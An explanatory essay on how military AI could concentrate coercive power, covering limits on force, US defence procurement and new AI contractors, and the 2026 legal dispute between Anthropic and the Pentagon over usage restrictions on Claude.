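# Concentration of military power through AI: contractors, states and the limits on force

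## Coercive power and what has limited it

Coercive power is the ability to compel people or states by force or the threat of it. Police officers exercise it when they make an arrest, and a navy exercises it when it closes a strait. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* traces the idea from Thomas Aquinas through Hobbes, Locke and Kant to J. R. Lucas, who wrote in 1966 that a man is coerced when someone uses force against him or when the threat of force determines his behaviour. Hobbes and Kant thought that there could be no justice without a state able to coerce. Locke was warier, because he thought that sovereigns' ability to organise force and violence made them worse oppressors than private people.

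No ruler can compel a whole country alone. Using force on any scale takes soldiers, officers, clerks, suppliers and lenders, and often the consent of a legislature, and any of these may refuse to cooperate. Coercive power becomes more concentrated when a leader needs the cooperation of fewer people or bodies to use force. This is different from a growth in force. A country can double its army without concentrating power if the same parliament must still approve the money and the soldiers must still agree to fight, and power can become much more concentrated even as an army shrinks.

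Concentration can occur in four places:

- between states, when one country no longer needs the consent or credit of others to get its way by force;
- between the branches of a government, when a president or prime minister can send forces without the legislature or against the courts;
- between a government and its suppliers, when one side can dictate to the other how to use a weapon or a piece of software;
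- between commanders and those they command, when an order needs fewer people to carry it out.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that AI could bring intense concentration of power both within countries and between them. Concentration can rise in one place and fall in another, which makes the role of suppliers hard to judge. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) records that in February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, insisted on limits to the model's military use, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. A supplier that can refuse is one more body whose cooperation the government needs, so its refusal works against concentration in the executive, even though it gives an unelected private company a say in how the military uses AI.

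### Four kinds of limit

A limit on force is effective if it can stop, delay or punish a use of force in practice. Many formal limits have no such effect. Effective limits come from law, the need for political approval, material cost, and the possibility that the people who must carry out an order will refuse.

Law recently limited a president's use of troops at home. In autumn 2025 President Trump tried to deploy the National Guard, part-time soldiers who normally answer to state governors, in Chicago, where people were protesting against immigration enforcement. A judge blocked the deployment on 9 October, and on 23 December the Supreme Court left that order in force by six votes to three, as Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Rejects Trump Use of National Guard in Chicago* (2025) reported. The dispute was over a statute that lets a president take command of the Guard when "unable with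 the regular forces to execute the laws". According to Just Security's *Trump v. Illinois*, six justices read "regular forces" as the active-duty military. Another statute, the Posse Comitatus Act, bars that military from enforcing the law without express permission, and five of the six concluded that the president could not claim to be "unable" to execute the laws with forces that had no legal authority to execute them. Trump then announced that the Guard would leave Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland, but promised to return, perhaps in a "stronger form". The Insurrection Act, which permits domestic deployments in some circumstances, may still offer a way round the ruling. The limit also depended on the president's compliance, because a court has no troops to enforce its orders.

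Political approval can bind a leader even where the law does not require it. A British prime minister may legally send forces into action without asking Parliament. David Cameron still sought its approval for military action in Syria on 29 August 2013, lost by 285 votes to 272, and dropped the plan. Strong (2023), in *Does Parliament decide on war?*, recalls that many observers, Strong included, thought a new constitutional convention had emerged. Prime ministers found it easy to avoid. In 2015 Cameron approved two drone strikes in Syria without a vote, citing speed and secrecy. In 2018, during the Easter recess, Theresa May ordered an operation very like the one MPs had vetoed. She later argued that Parliament needed a say beforehand only on large deployments of ground troops. MPs did not censure her, partly because many of her critics agreed with the strikes. The exemptions all cover operations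 that are quick or secret, or that put few soldiers on the ground.

The financial cost of using force can extend beyond weapons to a country's currency, as Britain learned at Suez in 1956. After Egypt nationalised the canal company, Israel invaded the Sinai on 29 October, and Britain and France began their own offensive two days later. The Bank of England was already spending its dollar reserves to hold the pound at $2.80. According to Boughton (2001), in *Was Suez in 1956 the First Financial Crisis of the Twenty-First Century?*, this gradual loss became a speculative attack once the fighting started. Only the United States could arrange a rescue, and it would not do so while British troops stayed in Egypt. The cabinet agreed to a ceasefire on 6 November. On 3 December it accepted full withdrawal, a day before the Chancellor, Harold Macmillan, had to reveal that reserves had fallen below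 the $2 billion that the Bank treated as its floor. The United States immediately backed a $1.3 billion package from the International Monetary Fund. Britain had a current account surplus all year, but it was vulnerable because it had gone to war against the wishes of the state that could save its currency. Financial pressure does not fully explain the outcome, since France and Israel also withdrew without facing serious speculation against their currencies.

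The last kind of limit is refusal. On 26 February 1917, by the Russian calendar, troops in Petrograd, then the capital, sided with the crowds and fired on the police. The mutiny spread, the authorities lost the city, and Nicholas II abdicated on 2 March. 1914-1918-online's *From War to Revolution* gives both this older account of the February Revolution and a rival one. The monarchy had survived more than a year of revolt around 1905, and some historians explain its fall after a few days of pressure in one city by the telegrams that six of the seven front commanders sent demanding that Nicholas go. In both accounts the tsar fell because people he needed would no longer serve him, but they disagree about which people mattered. An army that could do without ordinary soldiers would have saved the throne if their refusal was decisive, but might not have if the generals' was. Refusal can also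 stop generals. That August, a delegation persuaded General Kornilov's troops to halt their advance on Petrograd.

Law and political approval also rely on this last limit. A court order or a lost vote cannot physically stop a leader, but it can deter one, partly because the leader cannot be sure that officers and officials would go along with defying it.

### Eisenhower's warning and the iron triangle

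A legislature is a poor check on military plans if its members have other reasons to approve them. President Dwight Eisenhower, who had commanded the Allied armies in western Europe in the Second World War, addressed that danger in a televised farewell speech on 17 January 1961. People remember the speech for the phrase "military-industrial complex" and often forget that Eisenhower first defended the arms industry. In the National Archives' transcript, *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address (1961)*, he calls the military establishment vital to keeping the peace and asks for arms "mighty, ready for instant action". He said that the United States had no armaments industry until the Second World War, and that civilian manufacturers could make weapons when needed. The country could no longer risk such improvisation, he said, and now had a permanent arms industry and three and a half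 million people in the defence establishment. He acknowledged the "imperative need" for this development.

Eisenhower feared "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought", a danger that does not require a plot. An industry that depends on military spending and armed forces that depend on that industry will push policy in one direction even if everyone in both is honest. In a less quoted warning, he said that public policy might become "the captive of a scientific-technological elite". Conversely, he worried that federal money would dominate the nation's scholars, since the government was paying for a growing share of research. AI has partly reversed the government's leading role. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, repeat an observation by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison that governments led the development of nuclear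 weapons, whereas private companies are driving AI. They also describe a growing coalition between arms makers and AI companies.

Eisenhower's remedy, "an alert and knowledgeable citizenry", depends on public access to information. But the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute in New York, wrote in March 2026 that even basic facts about the Pentagon's AI systems, such as which types it is adopting and how well they work, are often hidden from Congress and the public.

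Political scientists call the arrangement that worried Eisenhower an "iron triangle" of legislators, the armed forces and contractors. Legislators vote the money, the armed forces use it to order weapons, and contractors fill the orders and return part of the benefit to the legislators. *The Politics of Defense Contracting* (Adams, 1981) was the first systematic study of the arrangement, and covered eight leading American contractors, including Boeing, General Dynamics and Northrop. The channels of influence it describes are ordinary and mostly public: Washington offices, campaign contributions, the hiring of government personnel, and seats on federal advisory committees. Employment is another channel. The Modern War Institute at West Point points out that defence business eventually means jobs in a congressional district, so a member who votes against a weapon may be voting against jobs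 at home.

The triangle explains military spending better than it explains decisions to go to war. A legislator can fight to keep a missile plant open and still vote against using the missiles, and contractors can shape a budget without commanding anyone. The triangle affects coercive power indirectly, by giving the legislature that should scrutinise military projects a stake in continuing them. This makes political approval a less effective limit. AI suppliers have begun to join the triangle. The Brennan Center found that industry leaders are gaining a larger role in making policy on how the Pentagon buys, tests and oversees the technologies they sell.

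### Three kinds of military AI

Military AI ranges from software that predicts when an engine will need repair to drones that kill. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes in nine countries, orders this range by whether a system is directly involved in lethal force and by how much of the decision-making people hand over to it. Three kinds of system are relevant to the limits described above.

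An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. There is no agreed international definition, according to a Congressional Research Service primer (2026), but the Pentagon's definition in Directive 3000.09 has opened with similar wording since 2012. Turkey's Kargu-2 drone, an existing example, can find and attack human targets on its own, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025).

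A decision-support system analyses data and recommends targets or actions for a person to approve. One example is the Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir builds for the US military.

Foundation models, such as Claude, are AI models trained on broad data and usable for many tasks. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to supply such models (Klare, 2026, *AI Goes to War*).

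A foundation model can run inside a decision-support system, which can pass targets to a drone, so the boundaries between them are loose. For that reason, *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software that merges sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system.

Autonomous weapons most directly weaken refusal as a limit on force. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a human operator can control only one drone and may refuse an unethical order. Autonomy removes both constraints. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described the result as too few "fingers on the button". In the summary by The Decoder, a technology news site, a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. Someone would still have to arm and repair the drones, so some people could still refuse, though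 far fewer than before. The same weapons could also weaken the limits set by material cost and parliamentary approval. Some programmes aim to field them in large numbers for a fraction of traditional military costs, and a force with few soldiers fits within the exemption from a parliamentary vote that May claimed in 2018.

Decision-support systems could weaken the legal limits on force. The laws of war depend on someone judging whether a target is lawful. Commanders and operators should verify the machine's targets independently, but the Brennan Center warns that they may become too willing to defer to its recommendations, in which case the legal duty would still exist but would no longer be an effective limit. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, see a problem that starts earlier. These systems filter the information that reaches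 commanders and so shape the options they consider, which means a person can approve every strike while having had little part in choosing it. They also find that the faster pace of operations changes how political control over force works.

Leaders now need the help of analysts and planners, who might object or resign. Foundation models can do some of their work, which could make refusal a weaker limit on leaders. They could also weaken the need for political approval. Many of the military's AI systems are proprietary, and the Brennan Center doubts whether even the Pentagon always has the data to check them. Legislators are in a worse position to do so. But foundation models are also the kind of AI that could most easily strengthen a limit. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that the effect on institutions will depend on whether AI mainly assists human oversight or replaces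 it. A model that drafts a strike plan could also check the plan against the rules of engagement, or help a small committee staff read procurement files that nobody now has time to read.

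## How military AI is bought and who supplies it

In the United States, a military AI system usually starts as part of a funding request in the president's annual budget. Congress decides how much to grant. A Pentagon office then chooses a type of contract and a company, and the armed forces come to rely on what the company delivers. People outside the Pentagon can question or stop a project at several points in this process, but only if they can see what is happening.

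### The budget request

For fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for "autonomy and autonomous systems". *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub 2026), the Brennan Center's procurement analysis, explains why this is a poor measure of AI spending. The figure includes the full cost of drones and remotely operated weapons, of which AI is only a part. It leaves out AI in other weapons and surveillance systems, as well as software that predicts repairs, finds supply bottlenecks or automates office work. Intelligence agencies may also keep their AI spending secret. Past requests don't show a reliable trend either, because the categories keep changing. The Pentagon reported $3.7 billion for autonomy in 2020 and $1.7 billion in 2021, and a separate figure for AI of $1.8 billion in both 2024 and 2025.

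The Pentagon's request for fiscal 2027 is far larger, at $53.6 billion for "autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics" (the last meaning the supply of forces under attack), according to DefenseScoop (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) puts the figure at $54.6 billion, within a total that also includes defences against drones. The money is for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an office that received $225.9 million in 2026. The 237-fold increase partly reflects a broader category, since the new figure combines all unmanned efforts, including maintenance and training, according to a Pentagon official quoted by Task & Purpose. The request is also four times the previous year's $13.4 billion, but those two categories differ too. The Pentagon clearly means to increase drone spending steeply, but these totals cannot show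 by how much.

Much of this money depends on an unusual route through Congress. The Pentagon wanted $1.15 trillion of its $1.5 trillion budget to come from annual appropriations and $350 billion from reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget legislation with a bare majority instead of the 60 votes that most bills need. In October 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was still seeking $50 billion for drones through reconciliation (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*). The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, had already talked of giving up some "exquisite" weapons to pay for cheap autonomous ones if reconciliation failed (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*).

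Senators from the president's own party objected to this use of reconciliation. In November the Republican-led Senate Appropriations Committee cut a $17 billion request for Golden Dome, a planned missile shield that will rely on AI, and warned that reliance on reconciliation "threatens" the programme, according to Lawrence (2026) in *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the committee complained that one-time money gives industry no stable signal, and that the Pentagon had committed only half the funds from the previous reconciliation law almost a year after Congress passed it. The committee still proposed about $92 billion more than the president's discretionary request, for priorities that included drones.

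Money that Congress has approved may never reach a supplier. Press reports often give a contract's ceiling, which is the most the government may spend under it and can be many times the amount the government has committed. Toh and Ayoub list both the ceiling and the committed amount for contracts with Palantir and with Anduril, which makes drones and other autonomous weapons.

| Contract | Start | Committed | Ceiling |
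|---|---|---|---|
| Palantir: software for the whole Army | July 2025 | $71 million | $10 billion |
| Palantir: development of the Maven Smart System | June 2024 | $293 million | $1.3 billion |
| Anduril: air defence for Special Operations Command | January 2022 | $906 million | $968 million |
| Anduril: counter-drone systems for the Navy | March 2025 | $54.5 million | $2.5 billion |
| Anduril: augmented-reality headsets for the Army | April 2025 | $139 million | $22 billion |

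### Contracts with less scrutiny

Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a rulebook on competition, accounting and the government's right to examine costs. Other Transaction agreements are contracts outside that rulebook. Officials and companies start from a "blank sheet of paper", in the words of GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress. Congress first allowed the Pentagon's research agency to use them in 1989, and later extended them to the whole department and to prototypes and production. For a prototype, one of four conditions must hold:

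- a "nontraditional" contractor or a nonprofit research institution takes part;
- all the significant participants are small businesses or nontraditional contractors;
- industry pays a share of the cost;
- a senior official approves the agreement because of exceptional circumstances.

If the Pentagon holds a competition for a prototype under an agreement called an Other Transaction, and the prototype succeeds, it can order production from the same company without another competition. The Pentagon committed $1.8 billion through Other Transactions in 2016 and more than $18 billion in 2024. The 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, together worth up to $800 million, are Other Transactions.

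Congress meant these agreements to attract newcomers, but the definition of "nontraditional" is so broad that Microsoft qualifies. Toh and Ayoub write that most of the money has gone to prime contractors, the companies that hold major weapons contracts directly with the government. GAO's figures are too incomplete to show whether this is right. Between 2021 and 2024, the four traditional arms makers among the ten largest recipients received $8.2 billion directly, about 13% of the total. But at least another $24.5 billion went to organisations that manage consortia and pass most of the money on to members, and GAO found that the Pentagon has no overall data on nontraditional companies' participation.

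The Pentagon sends Congress a yearly list of its Other Transaction agreements but does not publish it, and the agreements are missing from USAspending, the usual public database of federal contracts, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026). Frank Kendall, who ran Pentagon procurement under President Obama and encouraged some use of these agreements, told the magazine that they are a perfect way to make sweetheart deals.

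A second rule, the Truth in Negotiations Act of 1962, requires a company that sells to the government without adequate price competition to hand over its cost data and certify them as accurate, complete and current. If the data prove wrong, the government can reclaim money. The rule originally applied to contracts above $100,000. Inflation alone would have brought that limit to a little over $1 million by now, but the National Defense Authorization Act for 2026 raised it from $2.5 million to $10 million for contracts signed after 30 June 2026, according to the legal blog Inside Government Contracts (2026). A company can also split its sales to stay below the limit. TransDigm, which sells spare parts, did so for 95% of its contracts between 2017 and 2019 and made $20.8 million in excess profits, according to Toh and Ayoub. The 2026 act also raised the approval limit for awards without competition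 from $10 million to $100 million, as Taft's *FY26 NDAA* notes.

Commercial products are exempt from the duty, on the theory that a company with many private customers faces competition on price. In the 1990s Congress widened the exemption to cover military products "of a type" that the public or businesses use. The Pentagon has applied it to licences for the Maven Smart System and to Anduril's underwater drones. Palantir sells similar software to companies that manage supply chains, and Anduril says it builds its drones from off-the-shelf parts. But few private customers need software that handles classified data or drones that carry weapons, so a contracting officer has little to compare the price with. Honeywell doubled the price of its engine for the Chinook helicopter after the engine was classed as commercial.

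Some Pentagon officials favor scrutinizing contractors' costs. GAO reviewed 18 weapon systems that began under Other Transactions and found that officials planned to switch ten of them to standard contracts for production, partly to see the contractor's costs and avoid overpaying. GAO chose the systems from portfolios that used these agreements heavily, so the result is weak evidence about the Pentagon as a whole.

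### The case for looser rules

Reformers argue that the Pentagon's procurement rules keep competitors out. Companies have told GAO that they avoid the Pentagon because it takes too long to award contracts, wants rights over their intellectual property and requires an accounting system that no other customer needs. A start-up can also run out of money between a successful prototype and a production contract, a gap the industry calls the Valley of Death. An arms maker with a large compliance department can cope with these rules and delays. Palantir often recalls that it had to sue the Army in 2016 before it could win a contract. It relied on a law that requires the Pentagon to look for commercial products before it develops its own. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, also argues that excessive regulation and bureaucracy have left the West unable to deter China.

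Old rules that only incumbents can afford to follow do protect incumbents, and software bought slowly may be obsolete when it arrives. These points support the argument about entry, but they do less to justify raising the contract threshold for cost disclosure. Federal law now exempts nontraditional contractors from disclosure whatever the size of the contract, so a start-up gains little from the higher threshold. The change benefits older companies with contracts between $2.5 million and $10 million. Toh and Ayoub add that the act requires only costs that companies already track, and that companies can claim compliance expenses back from the government.

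Industry has pushed for more Other Transactions since at least 2018, and in March 2025 Hegseth made them a default way to buy software. The order had little visible effect in its first months. GovWin's *An Update on Defense Other Transaction Authority and Commercial Solutions Opening Use* (2025) found no real increase in spending through them, and GovSpend, another market-data company, counted $18.3 billion of it across the whole government in fiscal 2025, slightly less than the year before. Most of the growth in this spending came earlier, under administrations of both parties.

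### Old suppliers and new ones

Reformers and their critics agree that the arms industry has too few competitors, and trace this to the 1990s. In the autumn of 1993 William Perry, then deputy secretary of defence, invited about two dozen executives to dinner at the Pentagon and told them to expect a lasting fall in military spending. People in the industry call the dinner the "Last Supper". Over the next two decades, mergers reduced more than 75 companies to five: Lockheed Martin, RTX (formerly Raytheon), General Dynamics, Boeing and Northrop Grumman. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the five now receive about a third of the Pentagon's annual contract money.

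Established defense contractors still dominate. By Toh and Ayoub's count, Lockheed Martin earned $76 billion in contract revenue in fiscal 2025 and RTX earned $35 billion, while Anduril earned $912 million and Palantir $903 million. Lockheed Martin alone earned about 42 times as much as the two newcomers combined.

The newcomers have grown faster than most contractors. Toh and Ayoub took the 100 contractors with the highest defence revenue in 2025 and compared their median annual revenue growth since 2016. Anduril came first, at 143%, and Palantir fifth, at 54%. Such growth is not limited to AI companies, since a German missile maker and two construction firms ranked between Anduril and Palantir. Because the sample is drawn from the largest contractors of 2025, it leaves out any that grew fast and then failed. The measure also favours companies that start from almost nothing, so Toh and Ayoub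 made a second comparison, between each company and the 20 contractors closest to it in size in the first year that it earned more than $10 million. Palantir rose from $15 million in 2011 to $903 million in 2025, and Anduril from $27 million in 2019 to $912 million. That is compound growth of about 34% a year for Palantir and 80% for Anduril, still well ahead of most of their peers.

Investors expect much more. In February 2026 Palantir's market value was $324 billion, higher than that of any but one of the five big prime contractors. The Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, calls the rise of the new companies the arms industry's biggest shift in five years, and expects contracts already signed to place them among the top contractors within several years. It leaves open whether the older firms will lose business. They may add AI to aircraft and missiles that the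 Pentagon would have bought from them anyway.

### What an index of concentration misses

Economists measure the concentration of a market with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares of all the firms in it:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding up the squares of firms' market shares, which gives large firms extra weight. With shares in per cent, it runs from almost 0 for a market of countless tiny firms to 10,000 for a monopoly. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

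For example, Hartung and Semler's *Profits of War* reports that over five years Lockheed Martin received $313 billion in Pentagon contracts, RTX $145 billion, General Dynamics $116 billion, Boeing $115 billion and Northrop Grumman $81 billion. If these five were the whole market, their shares would be about 40.6%, 18.8%, 15.1%, 14.9% and 10.5%, and the squares of those shares would add up to roughly 2,570.

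But the five firms receive only about a third of all contract money. When their shares are measured against everything the Pentagon buys, each is a third as large and its square a ninth as large, so the five add about 285 to the index. The remaining firms add at most about 235, because none has a larger share than Northrop Grumman's 3.5%. The index for all Pentagon contracts is therefore between about 285 and 520, which would normally suggest healthy competition. This figure is no more useful than the first, because it includes firms that don't compete with each other, such as caterers and missile makers. A meaningful index needs a market whose products can replace one another, such as the market for fighter aircraft or the market for targeting software, and the Pentagon's published AI figures aren't detailed enough to calculate one.

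Even for a well-chosen market, the index can mislead if the firms share a supplier. Suppose ten start-ups each sell a tenth of the Pentagon's small drones. The index is 10 × 10² = 1,000, which suggests strong competition. But if all ten use one company's software, the index for that software is 10,000. A fault in the software could ground every drone, and the company could raise its price for all ten firms or cut them off. A milder form of this dependence already exists. Saildrone, which makes unmanned boats, and Shield AI, which makes software that pilots drones, both rely on Palantir for key components, and Anthropic has supplied its model to the military through Palantir's and Amazon's systems. Palantir can therefore benefit when its competitors win a contract, and more depends on it than its $903 million in revenue suggests.

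The US military also depends on Palantir. All its branches have bought the company's software, and in 2025 the Army merged 75 separate contracts with Palantir into one agreement. An army that keeps its data and plans in one system cannot easily move them to another, especially during a war. It may not control that system either. A September 2025 Army memo described "critical deficiencies" in a battlefield communications system from Palantir, Anduril, Microsoft and others, because the Army could not control what users saw or did. The Army says it dealt with the problems at once. The Pentagon had already become dependent on a contractor with the F-35 fighter. It left maintenance to Lockheed Martin and has struggled ever since to oversee repairs and control their cost.

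A supplier's refusal has the most effect when no other company can do the work, so a concentrated market does not always mean concentrated coercive power. Google left Project Maven, the forerunner of the Maven Smart System, after employees protested in 2018. Palantir, Amazon and others continued the work, and the project is now a permanent programme.

### Lobbying and appointments

The new suppliers have adopted the older ones' methods of influence. Palantir spent $4.4 million on lobbying in 2025, roughly double what it spent in 2020, and Anduril spent $1.7 million, roughly triple. Lockheed Martin spent $11.7 million and RTX $10.6 million, slightly less than before. For each dollar of defence revenue, Palantir spent about thirty times as much as Lockheed Martin, though Palantir also has business to protect outside defence. The Bulletin found that defence lobbying by nine AI companies with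 Pentagon ties rose from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade. Donations from these companies and their employees to the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy also rose by about 60% between 2022 and 2024. California-based Anduril has opened factories in Mississippi and Georgia and plans more in Ohio and Rhode Island, so its jobs, like those of the prime contractors, are spreading over more congressional districts.

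People also move from the industry into government. Toh and Ayoub list eight appointees of the second Trump administration who came from defence technology companies or the firms that invest in them. They include Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and a former partner at a venture capital firm, and Stephen Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defence, who used to run the investment firm Cerberus. Michael Obadal left Anduril to become undersecretary of the Army, where he is responsible for procurement strategy. He promised to give up his remaining Anduril shares and stay out of most matters that affect the company.

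In 2025 the Army also commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in a new Reserve unit. They were Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil (then at OpenAI) and Bob McGrew (formerly at OpenAI). They advise on AI strategy and on how soldiers should use the technology. The Army says they have no part in its contracts, but this only partly addresses the conflict of interest, because an adviser who persuades the Army that it needs more AI helps every company that sells it.

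The armed forces need people who understand AI, and most of those people work in the industry. These appointments and sums do not prove that influence changed any particular decision, since officials worried about China might have loosened the rules anyway. But they make it harder for Congress and the public to find advice from people with no stake in the answer.

### Other ways to organise supply

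In China the party-state claims the right to direct suppliers. Xi Jinping made military-civil fusion a national strategy in the mid-2010s. Under this policy, party and state bodies try to put the work of companies, universities and laboratories to military use, and to pass military technology to the civilian economy. In 2017 the party set up a central commission, chaired by Xi, to steer the policy. A law passed that year requires organisations and citizens to assist state intelligence work, and a 2010 law lets the state requisition civilian resources when it mobilises for war.

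The Chinese state's control over military suppliers is weaker in practice than on paper. State-owned arms groups and research institutes long dominated military supply in China, and secrecy rules and licences kept private companies out. Military-civil fusion was partly an attempt to let them in, so Chinese officials were trying to solve the same problem as reformers in Washington. But an American supplier can refuse a contract term, as Anthropic did, or sue the Army, as Palantir did. A Chinese supplier has no independent court or opposition party to turn to, so the leadership does not need its consent.

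The American government has taken a small step towards directing suppliers by becoming a part-owner of some of them. Williams (2026) reported in *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies* that a Senate panel proposed in June 2026 to limit the Pentagon's direct investments in companies and add an oversight board and regular briefings. Owning shares in a supplier gives a government more say over it, but also a financial reason to keep buying its products.

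Ukraine has instead decentralised its buying. In 2023 its government opened Brave1, a body that connects defence start-ups with grants, testing and military users. Drone units also earn points for hits confirmed on video, and can spend the points on drones and other equipment in an online market. A supplier whose drones fail at the front soon loses customers. The American procurement process gives suppliers slower feedback. The drones that American start-ups sent to Ukraine often broke down, were hard to repair and failed under basic jamming.

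This arrangement lets the people who use the weapons make more of the decisions, and it supports many small manufacturers. But many of those manufacturers have relied on parts from China, so dependence remains, and an index of Ukrainian drone makers would not show this shared source of supply. The arrangement also ties a unit's equipment to its record of hits, which gives soldiers a material reason to strike more often.

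## Who decides how a supplier's AI may be used

A company that sells missiles to the Pentagon has no say in where they are fired, but Anthropic sells Claude under a usage policy that lists things customers agree not to do with it. In 2026, two of those restrictions led to a presidential ban, two lawsuits and contradictory rulings on how far the government may punish a supplier that insists on its terms.

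### From contract to blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military work was looser than its public one, and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

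In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. From December, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, and the Pentagon's technology chief, Michael, exchanged draft clauses by email. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law was written before AI had its current capabilities. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into every contract through which the Pentagon buys AI services.

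Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold "any veto power" over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The designation would treat Claude as a danger to national security, even though invoking the Act would treat it as essential to national security.

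Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The formal determination followed on 3 March, based on a four-page risk memo by Michael, who was still negotiating with the company. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

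### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth relied on two laws, and each led to a different court.

| | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | 2010 | 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Conduct covered | sabotage, malicious functions, or acts that otherwise "subvert" a system | sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction, or acts that otherwise "manipulate" a product |
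| Court | federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
| Outcome | struck down, 27 August 2026 | upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled that Section 3252 is about covert acts, such as hiding malicious code in a product. Michael had argued in a memo that Anthropic's terms gave the company an "operational veto" and so met the definition. Lin replied that a supplier does not become a potential adversary by insisting on its terms, however stubbornly. Hegseth had also skipped steps that Congress imposed as safeguards. The law requires the secretary to tell congressional committees which milder measures he considered and why they would not work, but Hegseth sent six identical letters that did not discuss any.

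Lin then found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. Under the First Amendment test she applied, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for that response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech. Much of the evidence on motive came from Michael's memo, in which he wrote that the risk grew as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" through the press. Government lawyers answered that the Pentagon would have judged the risk the same way if the company had refused its terms without speaking publicly. But they also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model no matter what it signed, and Lin took this as a concession that accepting the terms would not have saved the company.

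She also held that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the government acted. A hearing might have corrected a basic error, Michael's warning that the company could disable Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic cannot reach, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and by the summer the government no longer claimed otherwise.

The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion on nearly every point. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read the 2018 law broadly. The trade group CCIA, which backed Anthropic in court, explains the reasoning in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". Neither definition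 requires bad intent, so an openly stated restriction can count as a supply chain risk regardless of Anthropic's reasons for it.

The majority then found ample support for the Pentagon's conclusion. The restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A recent dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work when needed. On free speech, the judges held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. They found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision. They also thought weighing the risks of a new technology was a job for the president and the secretary. The same court had shown this deference in April, during the war with Iran,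 when it declined to suspend the designation. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed financial harm to one company against judges managing how the Pentagon obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict".

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular" overreach, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Her dissent drew on the law's wording and legislative history to argue that Congress had in mind "nefarious actors" who work by deception. She also objected that the majority's definition of "manipulate", which requires no ill will, would make any contractor a supply chain risk if it were able and willing to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. *Why Anthropic Is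 Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) likewise argues that the majority relied on a dictionary where Congress's own words point to different threats.

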